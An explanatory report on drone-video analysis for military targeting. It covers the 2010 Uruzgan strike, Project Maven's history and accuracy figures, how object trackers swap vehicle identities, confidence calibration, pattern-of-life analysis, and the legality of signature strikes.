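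*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs the morning from the crew's transcript and Major General Timothy McHale's investigation. At 05:34 the screeners reported a possible weapon, and the pilot immediately passed this on as a possible rifle. Two minutes later they reported at least one child near one of the vehicles. The sensor operator swore and said he doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call children but not rifles. When the screeners reported two children at 05:38, he told the controller there were "two possible children". The screeners' messages, as an intelligence sergeant later read them to McHale, did not include the word "possible".

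At 05:40 the screeners wrote that a man had helped a child into a vehicle. The crew thought they saw a scuffle in the back of the pickup, and the pilot reported the potential use of human shields without asking the screeners. He and the sensor operator couldn't see weapons on most of the men, so they assumed the men were hiding them under their clothes. When the travellers stopped for dawn prayers, the sensor operator took it as a sign that they were Taliban.

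At 05:45 the controller told the pilot that the captain had called for aircraft as a precaution. By the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it had become a report that troops were already in a fight and that 35 to 50 Taliban were manoeuvring on their positions.

Shortly before 07:00, two F-15 jets flew over and the vehicles, now three, turned west. The screeners wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far away to be flanking the troops (circling round to attack them from the side). The crew's mission coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell, and nobody passed the screeners' view to the controller. The pilot later told McHale that assuming a flanking move was "the most conservative call", because it protected the troops on the ground.

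At about 07:30 the vehicles stopped for repairs, and the pilot relayed the screeners' count of 21 military-age males, no females and two possible children. After another exchange, the count changed from two possible children to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

The captain learned of more radio talk about fighters joining up, saw reports of women and children leaving nearby villages, and could hear a distant checkpoint under fire. He concluded that the convoy was about to finish encircling his force.

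The evidence looked quite different at his headquarters in Kandahar, where a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, arrived shortly after 08:00. Cowan asked how far the convoy was from the troops and was told 12.8 km. He saw no hostile act or intent in the video and recommended a show of force instead of an attack. At 08:20 a colonel at a higher headquarters telephoned to press for a strike, convinced that the vehicles were approaching Khod. He later admitted that he had missed the arrow in the corner of the video that showed their actual direction. The Kandahar headquarters decided to send helicopters to stop and search the convoy, but the captain commanding the troops did not know this and had already decided to attack. He said he reported that decision between 08:20 and 08:30, but McHale's team could not confirm it because its transcripts ended at 06:50.

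Two helicopters then destroyed the vehicles with missiles and rockets about 15 km from Khod. According to Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), the helicopter crews had heard about three weapons and 21 military-age males, but nothing about children.

All of the more than 30 people in the convoy were civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while the Los Angeles Times later reported at least 15 dead. The first military statement, ISAF Joint Command's *Strike under investigation in Uruzgan* (2010), described the group as suspected insurgents but acknowledged that troops had found women and children at the scene. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

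### Overload or expectation

Air Force and Army officials told Shanker and Richtel that the underlying cause was information overload. The crew had to watch the video while following dozens of chat and radio exchanges, and the officials believed the reports of children got lost among those messages. A senior officer said the deaths would not have happened "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately."

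The working conditions make this plausible. Shanker and Richtel describe a 25-year-old lieutenant at an intelligence centre in Virginia who spent 12 hours a day in front of ten screens, with as many as 30 chats open, a phone at one ear and a pilot's voice in the other. In Army tests, soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video often missed targets right beside them.

But the transcript doesn't fit well with the idea that a message was lost to overload. The crew read the reports of children aloud within a minute or two and argued about them, and they answered the message about flanking. They had one convoy to follow for hours, and at one point it stood still for half an hour. If overload were the cause, messages should also have been lost more or less at random, including reports of weapons. The weapon reports reached the captain quickly, while the reports of children reached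 him qualified as "possible" and the screeners' doubts about flanking never reached him.

McHale likewise found, according to the official release, that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything but an attacking force, and that the command posts failed to analyse the information they had. The release does not list too much data among the deficiencies. The U.S. Air Force (2010) also summarised the findings as problems of communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making. McHale wanted to abolish the term "military-age male" as well, because it implied that every adult man was a combatant.

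In a similar case in August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias (the habit of accepting evidence that fits what one already believes), limited communication and a heightened sense of threat.

Overload probably contributed in Uruzgan, since tired people with many messages to read rely more on what they expect to see. It may explain why the colonel missed the arrow better than why the crew argued about children. Still, expectation and poor communication account for more of the known errors. Extra staff did not correct them. The Florida centre had doubled up every position that night, and its screeners reported the children and doubted the flanking move. Software that drew a box around each child would have repeated a report the crew already had and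 did not believe. A direct line from the screeners to the captain might have helped more.

### Collect less, hire more or filter first

Even if overload was not the main cause in Uruzgan, the Air Force still had more video than it could examine. One option was to collect less. "We have enough sensors," Brigadier General Thomas Cole, who ran the Army's sensor programmes, told an industry audience, as reported in Nextgov's *Sensory overload* (2010). Baghal thought commanders would never accept a large cut, but she saw room for better priorities. A congressional audit in 2012 found that the Pentagon measured hours in the air and the share of requests it met, without distinguishing urgent requests from trivial ones. A patrol could count as a success merely because the drone had flown for 24 hours.

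By the end of 2011 the Air Force was already training about 2,000 more analysts, had converted seven Air National Guard squadrons to intelligence work and was relying on hundreds of contractors. Under the table's assumptions, 2,000 people can watch about 133 feeds, or 15% of one city-wide image. Adding staff also means more people sorting through data. According to CorpWatch, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, complained in 2008 that analysts, often thousands of them, spent much of their time looking for relevant data instead of interpreting it. Shanahan said in 2017 that "throwing more people at the problem" was the last thing he wanted.

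The remaining option was software, and Maven was founded to filter drone video with it. A program can process every frame from every feed and pass on the few that contain a vehicle or a person. According to CSIS, software now makes the first pass and analysts check its labels. The software can also run on the drone, so that footage of empty roads doesn't have to be sent over the satellite link. The drawback is that no one watches some of the footage.

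Another objection, which applies to any added capacity, is that demand may grow too. When the Air Force had 11 drone patrols over Iraq in 2005–2007, commanders said it was meeting a third of their requirement. With 65 patrols, they said it was meeting 21%. Those figures imply that demand rose from about 33 patrols to about 310, more than ninefold, while supply grew sixfold. Commanders can easily make requests, and wars change, so the figures don't prove that the new drones created the demand. But they suggest that clearing a backlog is unlikely to leave analysts with time to spare. Software has not stopped the growth in data either. In 2024 the Maven Smart System at the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

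## Detecting and tracking people and vehicles

Software that filters drone video has to recognise a truck in a patch of pixels, then work out that the truck in the next frame is the same one. Civilian researchers publish their methods and test results, which show how such software works and how often it fails. The Pentagon has released far less about Maven, and its few accuracy figures are hard to interpret.

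### From pixels to objects

A drone's camera moves and shakes, so even parked cars appear to move in the video. To stabilise the picture, software picks out fixed points on the ground, such as road markings, measures how far they have shifted since the last frame, and shifts the whole picture back by that amount. Anything that still moves is probably moving on the ground. *JitTrack* (2026), a paper on tracking from agile drones, compared camera shake with tracking errors in a standard set of drone videos and found that tracking software often confused one object with another while the camera was moving sharply.

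The next step is detection, usually with a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, people draw boxes around the trucks, cars and pedestrians in thousands of images and label each one. The network predicts boxes and labels for these images, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to bring the predictions closer to the human ones. After many rounds, the network can take a new frame and return a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. Several boxes often cover the same truck, so the software keeps only the highest-scoring one. It also discards any box that scores below the threshold.

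Tracking depends heavily on this list of detections. In *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016), Bewley, Ge and colleagues kept their tracker the same and replaced an older pedestrian detector with a neural network. This raised their result from 15.1 to 34.0 on a common accuracy score that starts at 100 and loses points for missed objects, false alarms and confused identities.

### Predicting and matching

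To turn separate detections into a track, the software first predicts where each object will be in the next frame, usually by assuming that it keeps its speed and direction. It then corrects the prediction with the new detection. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which in its simplest form is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the filter gives the detection. Suppose the filter predicts a car at 100 metres along a road and the detector puts it at 104. If K is 0.25, the new estimate is 101 metres, and if K is 0.75, it is 103. The filter calculates K from the uncertainty of the prediction and of the detection. When a car disappears behind a building, the filter keeps predicting its position without corrections, and the uncertainty of its predictions grows with every frame. K therefore rises, and the filter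 gives the next detection more weight.

When several objects are in view, the tracker also has to match detections to tracks. It gives every possible pair a score, which is low when the detection is close to the track's predicted position, and looks for the set of pairs with the lowest total.

| | Detection 1 | Detection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Track A | 2 | 3 |
| Track B | 3 | 9 |

Matching the lowest-scoring pair first would put A with detection 1 and leave B with detection 2, for a total of 11. Matching A with detection 2 and B with detection 1 gives a total of only 6. Ten tracks and ten detections allow about 3.6 million complete matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the one with the lowest total without trying them all.

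Bewley and colleagues matched detections to tracks using only how much the predicted and detected boxes overlap. In *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), Chou, Bui and colleagues combined three measures for tracking vehicles from drones. Distance from the predicted position has a weight of 50%, difference in appearance 40% and overlap 10%. To measure appearance, the network condenses the image of each vehicle into 64 numbers, and the tracker compares them with those stored for the track.

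A tracker's rules for unmatched detections and tracks determine what happens when a vehicle is out of sight. In Chou and colleagues' tracker, an unmatched detection starts a provisional track, which becomes permanent after three matches in a row. The tracker continues an unmatched track using only predictions for 30 frames, about a second of ordinary video, before deleting it. A half-hidden car tends to get a low detection score, so low-scoring detections can continue an existing track but can't start one. The tracker also doesn't store their appearance, because the box may include part of a tree.

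### Two pickups under a bridge

Suppose two white pickups, A and B, are driving side by side towards a wide bridge, A in the left lane and B in the right. A is the one that left the compound. The bridge hides both for a few seconds, and during that time A moves to the right lane for an exit while B moves to the left. The tracker assumes that both drove straight on. When they come out, it measures these distances between the predicted positions and the new detections:

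| | Pickup in left lane (really B) | Pickup in right lane (really A) |
|---|---|---|
| Track A | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Track B | 3.6 m | 2.0 m |

The correct matching has a total distance of 7.6 metres and the swapped one only 3.0, so the tracker swaps the vehicles' identities. The algorithm correctly finds the matching with the smallest total distance, but that matching is wrong because the drivers changed lanes.

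Colour could have prevented this. If B were red and the tracker added a 5-metre penalty for matching a red vehicle with a white one, the swap would total 13 metres and the tracker would choose the correct matching. The penalty would be close to zero between two white pickups, or at night in infrared.

After the swap, both tracks continue smoothly, each around a real pickup with a high detection score, so the record looks complete. If the tracker had given the pickups new identities instead, an analyst could at least see that the tracks had broken at the bridge.

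The mistake carries into every later calculation. If B drives on to a farm and parks there overnight, the software will record the farm as the place where the truck from the compound spent the night. A program that builds a pattern of life may then link the farm to the bomb-making group, and one that ranks targets may move B up its list. The software has also attached B's innocent history to A, so a search for vehicles that visited the compound will no longer find A. Playing the recording backwards doesn't necessarily help, because the tracker still has to match the same vehicles across the bridge, only in the opposite direction.

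A tracker is more likely to lose the right identity over a long journey, because each encounter adds a small risk. If it kept the right identity in 95% of encounters (an invented figure), the chance that it had made no mistake would be about 60% after ten encounters (0.95¹⁰) and 36% after 20.

A tracker can instead keep both possible matchings until the pickups do something that tells them apart. Bewley and colleagues considered such methods impractical for live tracking of busy scenes, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of objects. These methods are better suited to stored video, where analysts can wait for the result.

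### How often trackers lose an identity

Chou and colleagues compared six trackers on 20 drone videos of traffic and counted identity switches, which occur when a vehicle's track changes identity. They also ran the trackers on two stock videos in which three vehicles passed under a bridge.

| Tracker | Switches in 20 videos | Vehicles that changed identity, bridge video 1 | Vehicles that changed identity, bridge video 2 |
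|---|---|---|---|
| SORT (Bewley and colleagues) | 941 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSORT | 416 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| BoT-SORT | 382 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Chou and colleagues | 172 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OC-SORT | 153 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ByteTrack | 139 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

ByteTrack had the fewest identity switches in the main test but changed the identities of four of the six vehicles at the bridges. Six vehicles are too few to rank the trackers, and Chou and colleagues tuned their own tracker on the 20 videos used to test it, which they acknowledge may favour it slightly. Even so, a low overall count does not guarantee good performance at a bridge, where an analyst following one truck most needs it. Chou and colleagues' tracker failed when a vehicle stayed hidden for longer, giving a new identity to one that was out of sight for 50 frames.

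Tracking gets worse when the drone moves sharply. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, filmed 42 videos from a small drone that turned, climbed and zoomed sharply, some of them at night. They gave 11 trackers the same detector and counted between 256 and 6,452 identity switches per tracker. Their published scores imply about 263,000 labelled object positions in the test videos, and the tracker with the fewest switches still missed roughly 27% of them. They left out extreme weather for flight safety, so these results don't cover the conditions that appear hardest in the military figures.

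### Maven's first years

Maven began with detection. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, traces the idea to Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon. For a demonstration, a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, who approved the project in April 2017.

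The first task was to search video from the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which according to Government Executive then supplied about 95% of the footage from American drones and aircraft. Work set out three 90-day phases. The team would acquire algorithms for labelling data, then the necessary hardware and software, and finally put the technology into existing intelligence projects. Shanahan wanted to solve one manageable problem before taking on others. But Manson (2026) writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to target people and objects.

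The detectors needed labelled examples. According to the wiki article *Project Maven*, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand by December 2017, and a million were projected for the following month. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, writes that examples of what an object is not are often as important as examples of what it is. For instance, a network trained on few images of water tankers may mistake one for a missile launcher. Shelby Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which later took over Maven's computer vision.

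Some weapons appear in very few photographs. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* describes VIGILANT, a separate Air Force programme in which the software company Kitware built 3D models of such weapons to produce training images. If the modeller guesses wrongly what a weapon looks like, the network will learn the mistake. Liz O'Sullivan, who left the AI company Clarifai in January 2019 over its work on Maven, said in the same article that machine learning can only be as good as its labels.

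Google was Maven's original AI contractor. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, and the company decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to use AI for weapons, a commitment it dropped less than seven years later. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, though many accounts say that Google left in 2018. Another company maintained the algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought it and stopped the work.

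*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's reporting, dates the first deployments to December 2017, in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. Special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, but later got some use out of it with a contractor's help. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. However, Kraus reports that more than half of the detections were wrong. Shabibi notes that the models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so unfamiliar terrain probably wasn't the main problem.

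In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites. Manson writes that Cukor pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in wars because he thought that was the only way to improve them and teach troops to use them. He had a point, since no test range reproduces a war, but his approach meant that some testing took place where a wrong detection could contribute to someone's death.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

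The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. A 2024 news article carried by Nordot instead says the 84% and 60% figures are for identifying a tank, and gives 30% for snow. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) links the figure below 30% to desert terrain where the weather can abruptly change the landscape. If the tests covered only tanks, they are weak evidence of how well Maven recognises a pickup or a person.

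The published accounts also don't define "correct." If the 60% is recall, precision could be high or low. A reader would need the number of false alarms, the threshold, and a description of the test images, including how many tanks they contained and how many of those were camouflaged. It would also help to know how much time the human analysts had for each image.

In civilian work, Chou and colleagues' detector scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard detection measure, but their complete tracker scored only 21.56 on the 100-point scale. The tracker made only 172 identity switches, so missed vehicles and false alarms must account for nearly all the lost points. The paper doesn't specify which images produced the 0.99. If they closely resembled the training images, that could explain much of the gap.

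A detector's performance also depends on which classes it must distinguish. Pierson notes that an intelligence analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while targeting may require distinguishing a T-72 from a T-90. A detector that recognizes tanks well can still be bad at telling those models apart.

The 2024 figures are also old for software that changes so often. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which engineers developed and tested new versions of the Maven Smart System with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since the corps' 2023–2024 exercises, and Pierson calls computer vision mature and refers to models that outperform people working alone, but neither gives an accuracy figure. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists meeting or exceeding human performance in detection, classification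 and tracking as an aim. Military Times was still using the 2024 numbers in its coverage of the war with Iran. Maven would probably score above 60% on the same test today, but none of these sources gives a newer figure.

In a more recent estimate for different software, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. Ukraine's defence ministry puts the figure at 70% for its Avengers software. Without knowing the test conditions, readers cannot tell whether the two figures conflict.

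### Shifted conditions and false confidence

A network's accuracy usually falls when new images differ from the ones it was trained on. Snow hides outlines, a new camera changes the colours, and a steeper angle shows the roof of a truck instead of its side. Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were poorly adapted to the country, to snow and even to tanks. American staff collected more satellite images, and contractors retrained the models overnight on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Probasco describes a milder case, in which soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it.

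Both repairs depended on somebody noticing the problem, which may not show in the software's own confidence scores. In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received images from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The testers then switched to a sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right only about 25% of the time but its confidence score was 90%, which Simpson blamed on the training data.

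The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed in the test, so it can't show which change caused the poor result. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* later described the angle as the only change. The test involved one experimental program, so it doesn't give a general accuracy rate for Air Force software.

The mismatch between 25% and 90% is a failure of calibration. A detector is well calibrated if about 90% of the detections it scores at 0.9 are correct, about 60% of those it scores at 0.6, and so on. An officer who receives 100 detections with a score of 0.9 would expect 10 mistakes, but with Simpson's program there would be 75. Raising the score threshold wouldn't help if the wrong detections scored as high as the right ones.

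Networks are overconfident partly because of how they calculate their scores. Many compute a raw value for each class and convert the values into shares that add up to 100%. With raw values of 5 for truck, 2 for bus and 1 for tank, the usual formula gives truck about 94%. That share reflects only how the raw value for truck compares with those of the other classes on the network's list. If the list has no class for combine harvesters, the network may label one a truck with a high score. In a civilian example, a network identified an apple with 85% confidence. When researchers stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on the apple, the network classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

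Engineers can recalibrate a detector by checking a sample of its detections in the new conditions. If only 25% of the detections scored at 0.9 are correct, they can replace that score with 0.25. Recalibration makes the scores more useful but doesn't help the detector find more missiles. It also requires labelled images from the new place, which an army may not have at the start of a war. Pierson adds that American forces and intelligence agencies have little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores.

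### A fast filter with people behind it

The main reply to these figures is that software doesn't have to match a trained analyst to be useful, as long as people check what it finds. Pierson compares this arrangement to radiology, where software makes the first pass over a scan and a doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that NGA analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year using computer vision, though that figure doesn't measure their accuracy.

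Even a poor filter can help analysts find more tanks when they can't watch all the footage. Suppose a day's footage consists of 10,000 clips, 100 of which show a tank, and analysts have time to watch 1,000. If they choose clips at random, they will see about 10 with tanks and recognise 84% of those, or about 8. Suppose instead that software flags 60 clips with tanks and 540 without. Its precision is only 10%, but the analysts can watch all 600 flagged clips and recognise about 50 tanks. Even if bad weather cut the software's recall to 30%, they would recognise about 25, three times as many as without the software. The example treats the published 84%, 60% and 30% as recall, which may be wrong, and assumes that the analysts judge each clip independently of the software.

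The filter also misses 40 tanks in clips it didn't flag. The analysts have time to check another 400 clips, and if they pick these at random from the unflagged ones, they can expect to find one or two of the missed tanks. That is a small gain for a day's work, but sampling this way over several weeks would let them estimate how much the software misses, which they can't do by checking only flagged clips.

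People can only correct errors they can recognise. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the Air Force official Luke Cropsey argues for narrow uses of AI because operators then have a good sense of what the results should look like. An analyst can often see at a glance that a box labelled "tank" contains a tractor. A swapped track can't be spotted this way, because the box still contains a white pickup, which matches the label. To find the mistake, the analyst has to go back to the footage of the bridge and compare the vehicles that went in with those that came out. The tracker could help by listing every moment when it lost the pickup, along with the score of the matching it rejected.

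## Judging movement as suspicious: patterns of life and signature strikes

Even a perfect track of the white pickup would show only where it went and when. An analyst or a program still has to decide whether its journeys look like those of a bomb-maker or a plumber. Either can compare the movements with a written description of militant behaviour, look for changes in routine, or link vehicles and places into a network.

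### From tracks to habits

Software first breaks a track into events, such as stops. A simple rule might record a stop whenever a vehicle stays within 20 metres of one point for three minutes. Each stop has a place, an arrival time and a departure time, and several weeks of stops give a basic pattern of life. Analysts can also compile such a pattern by hand. The Intercept described "baseball cards" on which the military displayed a person's relationships and pattern of life.

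By 2011, Persistics, a system from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, could follow vehicles through city-wide video. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Report Details Government’s Ability to Analyze Massive Aerial Surveillance Video Streams* summarises the laboratory's own account of the system. Persistics could list every place where it had spotted a given vehicle, or every vehicle it had spotted at a given place, but neither list showed why anyone went there.

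### Matching a written description

A signature is a set of observable features that someone has decided to treat as a sign of militant activity. Matching takes the signature and the events from the track and the video as input, and checks whether the events meet each of the signature's conditions. A hypothetical signature might require a vehicle to visit a watched compound, take on a heavy load and drive towards a military base within two hours. A program can check the visit and the drive from the track, but the load has to be checked on the video. If all three conditions are met, the output is a match and the vehicle is referred to an analyst.

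A builder who collects cement from his cousin's compound and takes it to a job near the base also meets all three conditions. Adding conditions helps only if builders and bombers differ on them. For example, "handles the load carefully" would still include a builder carrying window glass.

A lawyer can read a written signature and object to a condition in it. But written signatures cover only behaviour that their writers thought of, and a group that learns the conditions can change its habits.

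### Flagging departures from a routine

Anomaly detection requires no description of a militant. The input is a history of ordinary events, from which the program learns a usual range. It then measures how far each new event falls outside that range. Suppose the pickup usually leaves the compound at about 07:00, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 20 minutes. One morning it leaves at 05:00:

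120 minutes early ÷ 20 minutes = 6 standard deviations

A program with a threshold of 3 would flag the departure. It outputs a score for how unusual the departure was but does not identify the reason, which may be that the driver is taking his wife to hospital.

The same method works for places. Persistics made a heat map of traffic density and could detect changes in the pattern. According to the ACLU, Livermore's scientists were also working on ways to find "deviations from normal social and cultural patterns". This is much harder because it requires enough examples of normal life. A program trained on one month of traffic might flag much of the town when Ramadan begins and people start shopping and visiting at different hours.

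Unusual trips are common in a large population. If 10,000 vehicles each make one odd trip every 100 days, the program will flag about 100 trips a day even when nobody is planning an attack. It will also miss an armed group with steady habits. If a van has carried explosives along the same road every Tuesday since the recording began, the program will classify the trip as routine.

### Linking places and vehicles

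Network analysis starts from a list of vehicles' visits to places. The program links two vehicles when they stop at the same place at about the same time, and it may strengthen the link each time this happens. The program then produces a diagram of vehicles and places, often with a ranking of those most closely connected to a known suspect.

Suppose the pickup and a taxi both stop at a bakery on 12 mornings in a month, while the pickup and a van meet once at a remote farm. A program that simply counts shared stops gives the taxi a score of 12 and the van a score of 1. A better program gives less weight to busy places. If 60 vehicles use the bakery each morning and only two were at the farm, dividing by those numbers gives:

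taxi: 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2  
van: 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5

The van now ranks first, which is more sensible, but its driver may have gone to the farm to buy a goat. Mechanics, doctors and shopkeepers cause a similar problem because they have links to many people, including militants.

The journalist Gareth Porter, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes*, argued that military link analysis counted calls and visits without distinguishing between kinds of relationship, so civilians who often dealt with insurgents appeared on charts of insurgent networks. The same article describes an air strike in Takhar province, Afghanistan, in September 2010. Special forces had been tracking phones and using the data to map social networks. They mistook Zabet Amanullah, a parliamentary candidate's election agent, for a Taliban official and killed him along with nine other campaign workers.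 The military insisted that it had killed the right man. The strike targeted a named person, so it was not a signature strike, but the identification also relied on inference from data collected remotely.

Other programs use the finished network to calculate which members to remove. CorpWatch describes Greedy Fragile, a program of about 30 lines that Paulo Shakarian wrote at the U.S. Military Academy in 2012. He wanted to weaken networks by attacking their mid-level members, because decentralised groups can replace a leader. CorpWatch found no public record that the drone programme had used Greedy Fragile.

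### Signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen

The best-known use of behavioural signatures began in Pakistan's tribal areas, along the Afghan border. In early 2008 President George W. Bush relaxed the rules for strikes there, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Geographical Imaginations. Operators had previously needed to confirm the identity of a suspected militant leader before attacking. Now they could attack a convoy that had the characteristics of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, provided they judged the risk to civilians to be low.

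Barack Obama inherited the practice. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, the CIA's deputy director told him that the agency could see many military-age men associated with terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were. "That's not good enough for me," Obama replied. He still let the strikes continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he authorised the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command to carry them out in Yemen too.

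Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar then at Melbourne Law School, argued that the vast majority of American drone attacks had been signature strikes. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), he cited a Reuters report that only 8% of 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010 were mid-level or senior enough for the United States to have known who they were beforehand. The figure gives his claim some support, but it doesn't measure the share of signature strikes, because some of the other 460 may have died beside a named target, and the CIA may have known some junior fighters by name.

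Heller also quoted an American official who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as strikes on named people. Defenders can fairly cite this as a sign that the signatures led to real militants, but it doesn't measure precision, because a method used much more often could kill more wanted men even if it were less precise. Calculating the precision of signature strikes would require a reliable count of everyone they killed.

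Official casualty counts were of little use for checking whether strikes had identified people correctly. According to the New York Times, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012), the Obama administration in effect counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic. Under such a rule, a farmer killed beside a militant is recorded as a combatant unless somebody investigates, and investigators could seldom reach these areas. Software trained on those records would learn from examples in which civilians were mislabelled as combatants.

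It is also unclear how much software contributed to these strikes. Geographical Imaginations wrote in 2012 that many of them followed sustained surveillance, which depended on video and a "suite of algorithms" for analysing movements and networks. But it identified no strike in which an algorithm had judged the behaviour. In its detailed example, the attack in Uruzgan, a human crew took prayer as a sign of the Taliban. For strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, outsiders usually cannot tell whether software assembled the tracks and analysts recognised the signatures, or analysts did both.

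### Heller's test of the signatures

Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, assessed whether signature strikes could be lawful. In a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he explained that the behaviour must be of a kind that would make the person a lawful target, and the attacker must have enough evidence that this person was engaged in it. Heller examined several of the roughly 14 signatures that the United States had reportedly used.

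| Signature | Heller's assessment | Condition or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Can be lawful | Merely being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen carry guns |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Can be lawful | A mainly civilian compound is a target only while in military use |
| "Facilitating" terrorism | Depends on the act | Supplying ammunition during fighting or guiding an armed group can qualify; providing food, lodging or money does not |
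| Being a military-age man in an area of terrorist activity | Never lawful | Most men in the area may be civilians |
| "Consorting" with known militants | Never lawful | The contact may be a relative or a customer |
| Travelling in a truck with other armed men in an area under al-Qaeda control | Never lawful | The men may be armed for other reasons |

The signatures that Heller rejected are among the easiest to automate. A program can combine a detection of men in a truck with a map of areas under al-Qaeda control, and the network program measures something very close to "consorting" when it counts shared stops. The signatures he accepted are harder to check from the air, because an analyst may need to know what is in a crate or who is using a building that day.

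Heller thought the evidence was likely to be weakest where the United States relied on signatures most. Confirming that someone belongs to an armed group may require weeks of tracking, intercepted communications and human sources. Signature strikes took place in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where such sources were scarce, and they mostly killed low- and mid-level militants, who seldom justified so much work. International law also had no agreed standard for how certain an attacker must be.

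The United States maintained that the law of armed conflict governed all these strikes. Heller argued that human rights law applied where there was no armed conflict, and that it would prohibit most signature strikes that the law of armed conflict permitted. He still accepted that some signature strikes could be lawful. Armies have never had to learn the names of enemy soldiers before firing on them, and unidentified men delivering ammunition to a battle can also be lawful targets.

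### American policy since 2013

Obama's 2013 guidance had a separate procedure for "terrorist targets other than high-value terrorists", such as vehicles carrying improvised bombs. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) interpreted this as covering signature strikes. Donald Trump replaced the guidance in 2017, and Joe Biden replaced Trump's rules in October 2022. Under Biden's rules, strikes outside conventional war zones required the president's permission and "near certainty" that they would not harm civilians (Kokotakis, 2023).

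The White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026) confirms that Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and reinstated the rules from his own first term. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to order air strikes and raids and broadened the range of people they could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*.

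The reinstated rules also require near certainty about civilians, but only based on "reasonably available information and means of verification". The ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* cites a New York Times report that Trump's first administration kept the higher standard for women and children in some countries but accepted "reasonable certainty" for civilian men, the group that signatures most often describe.

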